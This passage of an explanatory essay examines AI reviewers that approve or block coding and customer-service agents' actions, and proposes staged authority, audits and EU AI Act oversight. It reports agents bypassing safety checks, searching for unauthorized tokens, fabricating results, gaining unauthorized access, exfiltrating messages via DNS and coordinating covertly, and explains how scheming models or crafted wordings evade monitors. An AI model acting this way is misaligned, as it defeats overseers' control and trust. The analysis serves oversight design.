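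Telling the model "you wrote this" or giving it more time to reason had little effect on the bias, which depended on the action being part of the model's own earlier output. A developer can therefore avoid most of the bias by moving the action into a new conversation. Both Codex Auto-review and the classifier Anthropic described in March make a separate model call. A new conversation doesn't help with dangers that the model can't recognize in any context. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent's all-day session is unknown.

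### Wrong blocks as outages

A wrong block is usually a minor problem because the agent finds another way to do its task. It causes an outage when it affects many agents and they have no alternative.

Suppose 1,000 agents each maintain a server, and they all need to download a new security fix from an unfamiliar address. A reviewer with a rule against untrusted code could block all 1,000 downloads. If people were approving the requests, at least some would recognize the fix. With automated enforcement, every server would stay open to attack until someone changed the rule. Similarly, a reviewer that stops an agent from renewing a website's security certificate at night could take the site offline by morning.

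Security work is especially exposed to this because attack code looks dangerous no matter who is handling it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), reports that Claude refused to read another agent's code and that safety filters have begun to hinder the analysis of real attacks. Although Claude was declining a task rather than blocking an action as a reviewer, a reviewer also has to distinguish between using attack code and studying it.

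More evidence won't always stop the reviewer from blocking harmless tools. When Ravindran and Deochake let their system analyze the source code of 16 tools as well as their behavior, it found more risky features but also blocked more tools that were powerful but harmless. The test was very small, but a harmless backup program does read everything and send it elsewhere, so analyzing its code will reveal features that look risky.

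Automated security enforcement by antivirus software has caused wide disruption. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to misidentify `svchost.exe`, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. The program automatically removed or quarantined the file on computers running Windows XP. Many of those computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

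Much of this applies to AI reviewers too. The antivirus program's single wrong judgment reached every computer that had installed the update, and the block also cut off the normal way of delivering a repair. An AI reviewer could likewise prevent its own repair if it refused the command to install its corrected version. But the antivirus program removed something already in use, whereas an AI reviewer normally stops something new, so existing services keep running. A service can still go down if the block arrives halfway through a job, for instance after the agent has shut down the old version and before it has started the new one.

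Repeated connection attempts can make an outage worse. On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide after a contractor's faulty router installation. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Departures resumed that evening, but airlines canceled more than 18,000 flights over three days. Neither AI nor a security system caused this, but many agents that keep retrying could overload a shared service in a similar way.

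Claude Code limits repeated blocks within a session, but not the total across sessions. If a new rule wrongly blocks the same step for 1,000 agents, they can make 3,000 attempts before all reach three blocks in a row. Claude Code would then switch 1,000 sessions to manual prompts at about the same time. At 20 seconds per prompt, answering one from each session would take more than five hours.

### What agents and users do after a block

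An agent that is blocked may try a riskier way to finish its task. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent whose deployment failed a safety check tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent, after a login error, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which could have been meant for a different task. Ordinary checks had stopped these agents, not an AI reviewer, but a reviewer's refusal could prompt the same behavior. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and ends the agent's turn after repeated denials partly for this reason.

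An agent may also claim to have done something it couldn't do. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) calls this constraint-evasive fabrication and argues that common safety rules make it more likely when they combine with ordinary faults, such as a database that doesn't respond. The agent then can't follow all its instructions at once. For example, a customer service agent might have to give an answer, stay in its role and use only approved data while the approved database is down. If it invents the answer, there is no action for an action reviewer to block.

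Users have their own way around a reviewer, which is to turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people frustrated by restrictions switch to Full Access, where the sandbox no longer stops anything. A stricter reviewer can therefore end up preventing less harm. With both stages, Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of the overeager actions in its March test. The first stage alone would have caught 93.4%, but with about twenty times as many wrong blocks. If more than 11% of users responded by turning the reviewer off, the stricter version would catch fewer dangerous actions overall:

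*93.4% × (1 − 11%) ≈ 83%*

This assumes that users who leave have no other protection and have as many dangerous actions as those who stay. People who turn off safety checks may well take more risks than average, in which case even fewer of them would be enough.

### Why the logs make a reviewer look good

A reviewer's wrong blocks are easier to notice than the dangers it misses, because it records a reason for each block and users often complain about the wrong ones. It logs a missed danger as an ordinary approval, so someone has to discover the harm separately and trace it back.

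The effect on the apparent miss rate can be large. If *m* is the true miss rate and *f* is the share of missed dangers that someone later discovers, the records will show:

*apparent miss rate = m × f ÷ (1 − m + m × f)*

A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions will seem to miss 9.3% if people discover half of those misses, and 2.0% if they discover a tenth. A reviewer that misses half of all dangerous actions would seem to miss only 9.1% if people discovered a tenth of its misses.

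Taking people out of the approval process probably lowers *f*, since fewer of them see what the agent is doing. A company could therefore give its reviewer more authority, see the apparent miss rate fall from 9.3% to 2.0%, and conclude that the decision was right, even though the reviewer's actual miss rate had not changed.

Recent incidents at OpenAI show that a missed danger can stay hidden for weeks. On June 18, 2026, one of its agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics while looking for figures on drug spending. OpenAI found this nearly eight weeks later, on August 11, when it reviewed past model activity, and informed the Australian government on September 10. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, also reports that an agent in training reached an outside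 chatbot on September 20 by sending messages through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then discovered earlier cases of the same kind, some of which its monitor had rated as less serious than they were.

OpenAI had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it wanted, the people or systems interpreting the alert sometimes concluded that its requests hadn't reached outside services, when they had. These monitors watched agents during research and, unlike Auto-review, didn't approve actions beforehand. But the difficulty is the same, because a request that gets through without finding what the agent wanted can look like one that was blocked.

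Many cases may remain undiscovered. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* relays an Axios report that puts the number of incidents from recent tests and evaluations in the tens of thousands. That count includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents hadn't caused harm outside the companies, so it isn't a miss rate.

A reviewer can also stop working without appearing to. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines safety checks that stay switched on after a software change has moved or removed the information they need. If an email tool starts storing recipients in a new field, a reviewer that still reads the old field finds no outside addresses and approves every message, and the log looks normal, with very few blocks. On October 27, 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported intermittent failures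 in the part of its AI security service that detects unsafe topics (*Issues with AI Security for Apps*). Blocking any action that has no verdict protects against a reviewer that crashes, but not against one that returns "nothing found" because it received nothing to check.

### How rules loosen and people lose practice

A company that adjusts its reviewer by reading the logs will tend to loosen it. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the reviewer made 400 wrong blocks and missed 17 dangers. If people discover a tenth of the misses, the company hears about two of them and up to 400 wrong blocks. If it then relaxed a few rules, and wrong blocks fell to 200 while misses rose to 30, it would see up to 200 fewer complaints and about one more incident. It might still accept the change if it knew about all 13 additional misses, but it would be deciding with knowledge of only about one.

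An AI system that drafts rules from past decisions would have the same incomplete evidence. Each approval without a reported problem, including any that caused undiscovered harm, counts in favor of a broader rule. The broader rule then produces more approvals, which seem to confirm it. Anthropic has already seen the first step within single sessions, where its classifier sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent for a new one.

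Old permissions also tend to survive because nobody removes them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. A stored login may keep working long after the user meant it to expire, and an agent may take a procedure that succeeded once and reuse it where it doesn't fit. The survey found that researchers had studied how agents accumulate and retrieve such information more than how to govern or withdraw it. This supports the worry about looser rules, but the survey doesn't measure how quickly rules loosen.

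People also get less practice at spotting problems when an AI reviewer makes the decisions. At OpenAI's internal ratios, a programmer who would otherwise decide 72 requests a day would decide only about one every three days, and would know less about what the agent had been doing. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose the skill under these conditions, though the evidence so far comes from other kinds of work.

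The September 20 incident at least shows that people can respond slowly even when they are present. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic mechanism should have ended the training run but failed, and engineers stopped the run by hand only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI revised its procedures afterwards. Nothing suggests that these engineers had lost their skills, but people will rarely use a manual stop that is only a backup for an automatic one, so its faults may not show until they need it.

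### A reviewer that edits its own policy

In most current systems, the reviewer applies a policy that someone else controls. If the reviewer wrongly decides to allow a force push, a rule against force pushes still blocks it. If the reviewer can also edit the policy, the same mistake can lead it to remove the rule and then approve the push.

An auditor who compares each action with the rules in force at the time would also find no violation, because the reviewer had changed the rule first. The auditor would have to ask whether the change was right, and the only reason on file might be the one the reviewer gave.

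A reviewer can cause these problems without bad intentions. If it tries to reduce its recorded mistakes, it would remove the rules that cause the most complaints, which may include some that prevent the most harm. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to agents, and one of the classifier's default rules covers agents that modify their own permission settings. Ravindran and Deochake assume in their tests that no outside tool can tamper with the part of the system that evaluates the policy, so their results don't apply to a system in which whatever the policy controls can change it.

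Letting the reviewer tighten the policy but never loosen it would prevent the force-push problem. But a reviewer that adds a rule after every suspected danger will eventually block a good deal of ordinary work, and it would be unable to remove the rules responsible. It is better to let the reviewer propose changes in either direction, with each change taking effect only if a person approves it or the resulting policy meets a fixed list of conditions that the reviewer can't edit.

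### Manipulation and hidden intent

OpenAI is fixing the cases in which its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues still warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

Manipulation is a particularly bad form of shared error. In the example with 1,000 agents, a reviewer had a 10% chance of being wrong about an action that nobody had designed to fool it. An attacker can try many versions of a request in private until one works, then send that version to every agent that uses the same reviewer. The average miss rate then matters little, because the attacker has chosen a version the reviewer gets wrong. People can be deceived too, but a message that fools one person won't necessarily fool others.

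OpenAI also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, and the reviewer judges only the request. Or it could do everything inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

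Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary. Its classifier can stop an action that breaks a rule even if the model conceals its reasoning, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a bad plan whose individual actions look harmless. A model that concealed its reasoning and kept each action within the rules could still get past both.

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it said it didn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. But similar behavior can arise without anyone planning it. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reported that its training had accidentally taught the models behind the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to cheat and to contact one another. The models had been exchanging messages since May. A reviewer that judges one action at a time would have trouble catching this kind of coordination, since leaving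 a message is usually harmless.

A reviewer can also favor an agent without planning to. The leniency Khullar and colleagues measured has much the same effect as an agreement between two models to cover for each other, although the researchers consider it unlikely to have the same cause. Evidence that a model isn't scheming therefore doesn't show that it will report its own bad actions.

### When careless human approval is worse

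The best reply to these concerns is that the person the reviewer replaces may not have been checking much. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

The reply holds even if the AI reviewer's errors are shared, provided the people really are careless. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. If 1,000 people like those testers each reviewed the same harmful action and their errors were independent, almost certainly about 864 would let it through. If auto mode did the 1,000 reviews instead and its errors were completely shared, there would be an 11% chance that all 1,000 actions got through and an 89% chance that none did. It's hard to see why anyone would prefer the human reviewers in that case.

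With more attentive people, the choice depends on how much harm the company could recover from. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action by hand stopped about 60% of those that overreached. A thousand people who stopped the harmful action at the same rate would let about 400 through, still far more than auto mode's average of 110. But if the company could recover from 400 and not from 1,000, it might reasonably prefer the people.

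The comparison also depends on the kind of danger. The commands in Anthropic's study were plainly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognize them without knowing much about the user. Auto mode does worse at judging what the user meant to permit. The person who wrote "clean up the PR" knows whether that included a force push, and can quickly give the right answer if they read the question. For those requests, a reviewer that spots dangerous commands better than careless people do may still be a poor substitute for asking the user.

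## How to widen an AI reviewer's authority in steps

A company can let an AI reviewer decide one kind of action at a time, starting with actions the company can undo, and take the authority back if results get worse. The company is then more likely to find shared errors, wrong blocks and missed dangers while each mistake still does little harm.

Consider a hypothetical online shop whose agent answers customers and proposes refunds. It proposes 1,000 a day: 800 of up to $50, 180 of between $50 and $500, and 20 of more than $500. About 0.5% of them, or five a day, are improper, for example because the customer never sent the item back. Staff currently approve every refund. The shop wants an AI reviewer to take over most of that work, and sets these conditions (all the figures are invented):

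| Step | What the reviewer does | Evidence needed to go further | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records verdicts that have no effect | In 30 days, it catches more planted improper refunds than staff do and would refuse under 1% of proper ones | It has no authority to lose |
| Advice to staff | Recommends, and staff decide | No misses in 300 new planted refunds of up to $50, and a successful rehearsal of canceling queued refunds | Staff catch fewer planted refunds with the advice than without it |
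| Automatic decisions on reversible actions | Decides refunds of up to $50 | No misses in 300 planted refunds of $50 to $500, and 90 days without a forced return | Three misses in a batch of 100 planted refunds, or a new model |
| Wider enforcement | Also decides refunds of $50 to $500 | None, because larger refunds stay with staff | The same triggers, or an improper refund of over $50 that the shop has already paid |

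The shop waits 24 hours before paying any refund the reviewer approved. Money is hard to recover once it reaches a customer's card, but the shop can cancel the refund during that time. Even the last step gives the reviewer only level 3 of the five levels of authority, since staff still decide the largest refunds.

Researchers have proposed similar steps for agents themselves. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent starts by only observing and gains autonomy separately for each skill. Its first promotion needs a person's authorization, and later ones also need evidence that it performs the skill well. It is demoted automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also requires evidence for each level and automatically demotes an agent if a model upgrade worsens its results. Deciding separately for each skill makes sense for the shop too, because a good record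 on refunds doesn't show that delivery address changes will be handled well.

### What shadow mode can test

In shadow mode, the reviewer judges real actions and the software records its verdicts, but a person or another system still decides whether to allow each action. After 30 days, the shop can compare the reviewer's verdicts on 30,000 refunds with what its staff did.

The log-only mode in AWS's policy service can apply to every policy, or only to a new one while the others keep blocking. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* documentation advises customers to test policies in this mode before enforcing them, to avoid unintended denials and harm to live traffic. Such a trial is at least as important for an AI reviewer as for a formal rule, because the reviewer's verdicts are harder to predict.

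The reviewer's disagreements with staff are more informative than its rate of agreement, which would be high even if it approved everything. If the reviewer would refuse 1% of proper refunds, about 300 such cases will come up in a month. An employee who doesn't know which verdict was the reviewer's can settle each one. But comparing verdicts can't find refunds that both the staff and the reviewer wrongly approved.

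Shadow mode also can't show how the agent would react to a block. The agent never receives the refusal, so it has no reason to reword the request or offer the customer a voucher instead. The shop will see those reactions only once the reviewer's decisions take effect, so it should watch the first weeks of enforcement more closely.

Shadow runs can still be useful after a reviewer has authority. A new model can run in shadow mode while the old one continues to decide. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes turning an agent's repeated tasks into fixed routines. Its design keeps some shadow comparisons running permanently and uses a percentage of what the routines save to run them.

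### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the reviewer catches all *n* planted refunds in a test. Its true miss rate *m* could still be above zero, because a reviewer with that miss rate gets through *n* independent cases without a miss with probability:

*(1 − m)ⁿ*

The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n*

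With 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. If the true miss rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. A single miss raises the limit by more than half:

| Independent dangerous cases | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

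The cases have to be independent. If the shop writes ten stories about missing parcels and rewords each one 30 times, it may learn little more than it would from ten cases. The limit also applies only to the kinds of danger tested, so 300 clean cases about missing parcels don't show how the reviewer handles stolen accounts.

Good reviewers will often fail the test. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 improper refunds. Rerunning the test after a failure makes a pass weaker evidence. A reviewer that misses 1% has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The shop should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow.

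Few published results come near this standard. Auto mode still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after Anthropic improved it, and a reviewer with that miss rate would almost never get through 300 similar cases without a miss. The larger Qwen model that Jing and colleagues tested on formal permissions wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at just under 1.1%. A target of 1% therefore looks attainable for refunds with clear written conditions, but probably not for requests like "clean up my branches". For those, a company could compare the reviewer with its own staff on the same planted cases.

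### Planted tests and random audits

Dangerous cases turn up too slowly in ordinary work. The shop gets about four improper refunds of up to $50 a day, so it would need 75 days to collect 300, even if staff recognized every one. If only 10 in 100,000 actions were dangerous, a company would need three million actions to collect the same number. The collected cases would also be only those that somebody had noticed, which are probably easier to catch than the rest.

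The shop therefore uses test accounts to plant ten improper refunds a day, and its software discards them after the reviewer gives its verdict. The planted cases should look like real ones, and the shop should keep some of them from the people who tune the reviewer, just as Apollo kept one set of attacks from Anthropic.

Planted tests cover only dangers someone has thought of. To look for others, the shop also rereads a random 5% of the small refunds the reviewer approved, which is 40 a day. If all 3,000 refunds audited over 75 days were proper, the 3/*n* calculation shows that fewer than 0.1% of approved refunds are improper.

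That result sounds better than it is, because only 0.5% of proposed refunds were improper to begin with. The limit on the miss rate is roughly:

*(3 ÷ refunds audited) ÷ share of refunds that are improper = 0.1% ÷ 0.5% = 20%*

Even 3,000 clean audits can't rule out a reviewer that misses one improper refund in five. Audits are also slower than planted test cases to reveal a sudden change. If a new model began missing 20% of improper refunds, it would miss about two planted ones a day. It would also approve 0.8 real ones a day, and a 5% audit would find about one of these every 25 days. But an audit might uncover a group of customers using a trick that wasn't among the planted cases.

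The shop also returns to staff approval if the reviewer misses three planted cases in a batch of 100. A batch takes ten days, but the software makes the switch as soon as the third miss occurs. If the true miss rate is 5%, a batch has an 88% chance of triggering the switch, and at 10% this is almost certain. At the acceptable rate of 1%, false alarms occur in 8% of batches, or about three times a year. A trigger of two misses would cause a false alarm roughly every 40 days, and managers might start ignoring the alarms.

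### Tightening at once, loosening with a person

Suppose 40 new accounts ask a shop for refunds on the same kettle between 2 and 3 a.m. A reviewer that can add a temporary rule could stop these refunds before staff arrive. If it could also remove rules, someone might trick it into removing the shop's protections. The shop therefore lets the reviewer tighten rules immediately but requires a person to approve any loosening.

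*Progent* (2025) applies this idea to an agent's permissions. A language model proposes changes during a task, and a logic solver compares the actions allowed before and after. If a change only restricts what the agent can do, such as limiting Slack messages to one recipient, Progent applies it automatically. If the change allows any new action, such as reading email, an approver has to accept it first. A prompt injection can still lead the model to request more access, but the approver has to accept that request too. The protection therefore depends on the approver, and users can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

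This comparison needs formal rules. A solver can confirm that lowering a limit from $50 to $30 is a tightening, but it can't classify an edit to a prose instruction such as "use common sense with loyal customers". The shop can avoid that problem by treating every edit to a prose policy as a loosening.

Immediate tightening can cause an outage. If the manufacturer recalled the kettle that afternoon, for example, the reviewer has just stopped refunds for hundreds of customers who are entitled to them. AWS advises trying policies in log-only mode first to prevent this kind of mistake, but a reviewer responding to an attack can't wait for a trial.

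The shop compromises by limiting what the reviewer can do when it tightens the policy. Any rule it adds sends refunds to staff instead of refusing them, and expires after 24 hours unless a manager confirms it. When a rule expires, the policy returns to a version that a person has already approved, so the reviewer hasn't loosened anything itself. If the rule would have affected more than 5% of last week's refunds, the reviewer needs a person's approval before applying it. An attack that large would continue until somebody responded, though the payment delay gives staff a day to cancel the refunds.

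*Making Agents More Consistent* follows the same principle. Its system can reduce an agent's autonomy without authorization, but a person has to approve each increase. The paper concedes that asking people to authorize changes instead of catching errors is "a bet", and research on operator complacency shows that it can fail. The shop's manager is more likely to review a change carefully than someone clicking through hundreds of prompts, since there may be only one loosening to read in a month. But the manager could still approve it because the charts look good.

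### What stays outside the reviewer's control

Some limits shouldn't depend on the reviewer's judgment. The shop's payment software rejects refunds above $500 that lack staff approval, refunds larger than the original payment, and refunds to a different card. Claude Code's hard denies have a similar purpose, but a model has to recognize when they apply, whereas the payment software only compares numbers. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings, so the classifier decides only on the rest.

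While the reviewer handles only small refunds, the payment software also caps automatic refunds at $25,000 a day. Small refunds normally total about $20,000 a day. In ordinary traffic, even a reviewer that approved everything would let through only about four improper refunds a day, worth at most $200 in total. But an attacker who found a wording that always won approval could submit thousands of requests, and the cap would limit the loss to $25,000 a day. The cap would also delay genuine refunds in the rush after Christmas unless someone raised it in time.

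An approval should cover only the action that the person saw. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, software ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact tool and its inputs, and the approval expires. With a similar rule, an agent approved to refund $45 couldn't use that approval to refund $450, or use it again next week.

The reviewer's account can't edit the policy or the planted tests. The reviewer can propose loosening the policy, as the model in Zhang and colleagues' ActGov proposes rules, but a manager outside the customer-service team decides whether to accept the proposal. The manager comes from outside because the team's bonuses may depend on quick refunds, which would give it a reason to accept almost any loosening.

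Each log entry records the exact refund, the information the reviewer received, the rule and its version, the verdict, and the model that actually produced it. AWS recommends recording who made each human decision, when and why. If a faulty model update went live at 9 a.m., the shop could use the log to find every refund the new model had approved and cancel those still pending.

The shop also keeps earlier versions of the policy so that it can restore one quickly. Restoring one changes future decisions but doesn't recover money already paid. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in their survey. The shop may also be unable to restore an old model that its vendor has withdrawn, in which case staff have to review the refunds themselves. Reviewing 800 refunds a day at one minute each takes more than 13 hours of staff time. If the shop has already moved those employees to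 other jobs, it can't carry out its plan for going back.

Customers can appeal a refusal, and a person who hasn't seen the reviewer's reasoning decides the appeal within two working days. In Codex, by contrast, a retried action goes back to the same reviewer that denied it. Successful appeals also help the shop estimate how many refunds it wrongly blocks, though many customers with a valid claim will give up without appealing. Appeals can't replace audits, because nobody appeals a refund they received improperly.

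If the reviewer gives no verdict within ten minutes, the refund goes to staff, or at night waits until morning. AWS advises companies to set timeouts that pass a request to a second human reviewer or apply a safe default, and to monitor queue length. Waiting is a safe default for refunds but could be a bad one for an agent repairing a crashed server.

### How this compares with current practice

The shop's three sizes of refund fit AWS's three tiers of action (run freely, run with a notice to an operator, wait for approval) quite well. But a notice is useful only if the operator can still intervene, and the shop's 24-hour delay makes this possible.

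The tiers depend on the action's risk, not the reviewer's record, so they don't determine when an action can move to a less supervised tier. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also considers the environment. Under its scheme, an agent can change a development system freely, has to notify someone when it changes a test system, and needs approval to change the live system. It needs approval to delete anything on the development or test system and can't delete anything on the live one.

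The 3/*n* calculation supports Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally. To claim that the AI reviewer misses fewer than 0.1% of improper refunds above $500, the shop would need it to catch 3,000 planted cases without a miss, which would take 300 days at ten a day. Staff can review each day's 20 real refunds above $500 in under two hours, even at five minutes each. High-stakes actions are often rare enough for people to review properly, and they are also where it is hardest to collect enough evidence about the AI reviewer.

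Some of Anthropic's customers make similar exceptions. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so that he can read each review before it goes out. A manager at the health-technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and their habits don't show that the exceptions prevent harm. But a message to a colleague can't be unsent, even when little is at stake, so requiring manual approval fits the rule of automating reversible actions first. The Garner manager's setting is also more dependable than switching modes by hand, which a busy engineer can forget to do.

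A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reaches a similar conclusion. Its contributors think people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and they cite companies' own evidence that this approach is already under strain. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals required once an agent has shown that it is reliable. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often.

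The companion report doesn't address agents that pursue misaligned goals while working as engineered. This is a serious limit for any scheme that bases authority on past behavior, because a model that behaved well only while it had little authority would pass every step.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to:

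- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

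Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I. The Annex III systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, previously had a date of August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Annex I systems are regulated products, or safety components of them, that need an outside conformity assessment, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

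An ordinary shop's refund agent doesn't appear to belong to either group, and neither do most coding agents. If the agent assessed loan applications instead, Article 14 would probably apply, and the stop mechanism, appeals and payment delay would help the shop comply. A company whose agent sends rejection letters immediately would find it harder to show that anyone can reverse a rejection.

The duty concerning automation bias is limited. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that it divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and the organizations that use their systems. Awareness alone may not change much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, most developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents still often approved actions without close review. Tests with planted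 mistakes would show whether human overseers catch them, but Article 14 doesn't mention such tests.
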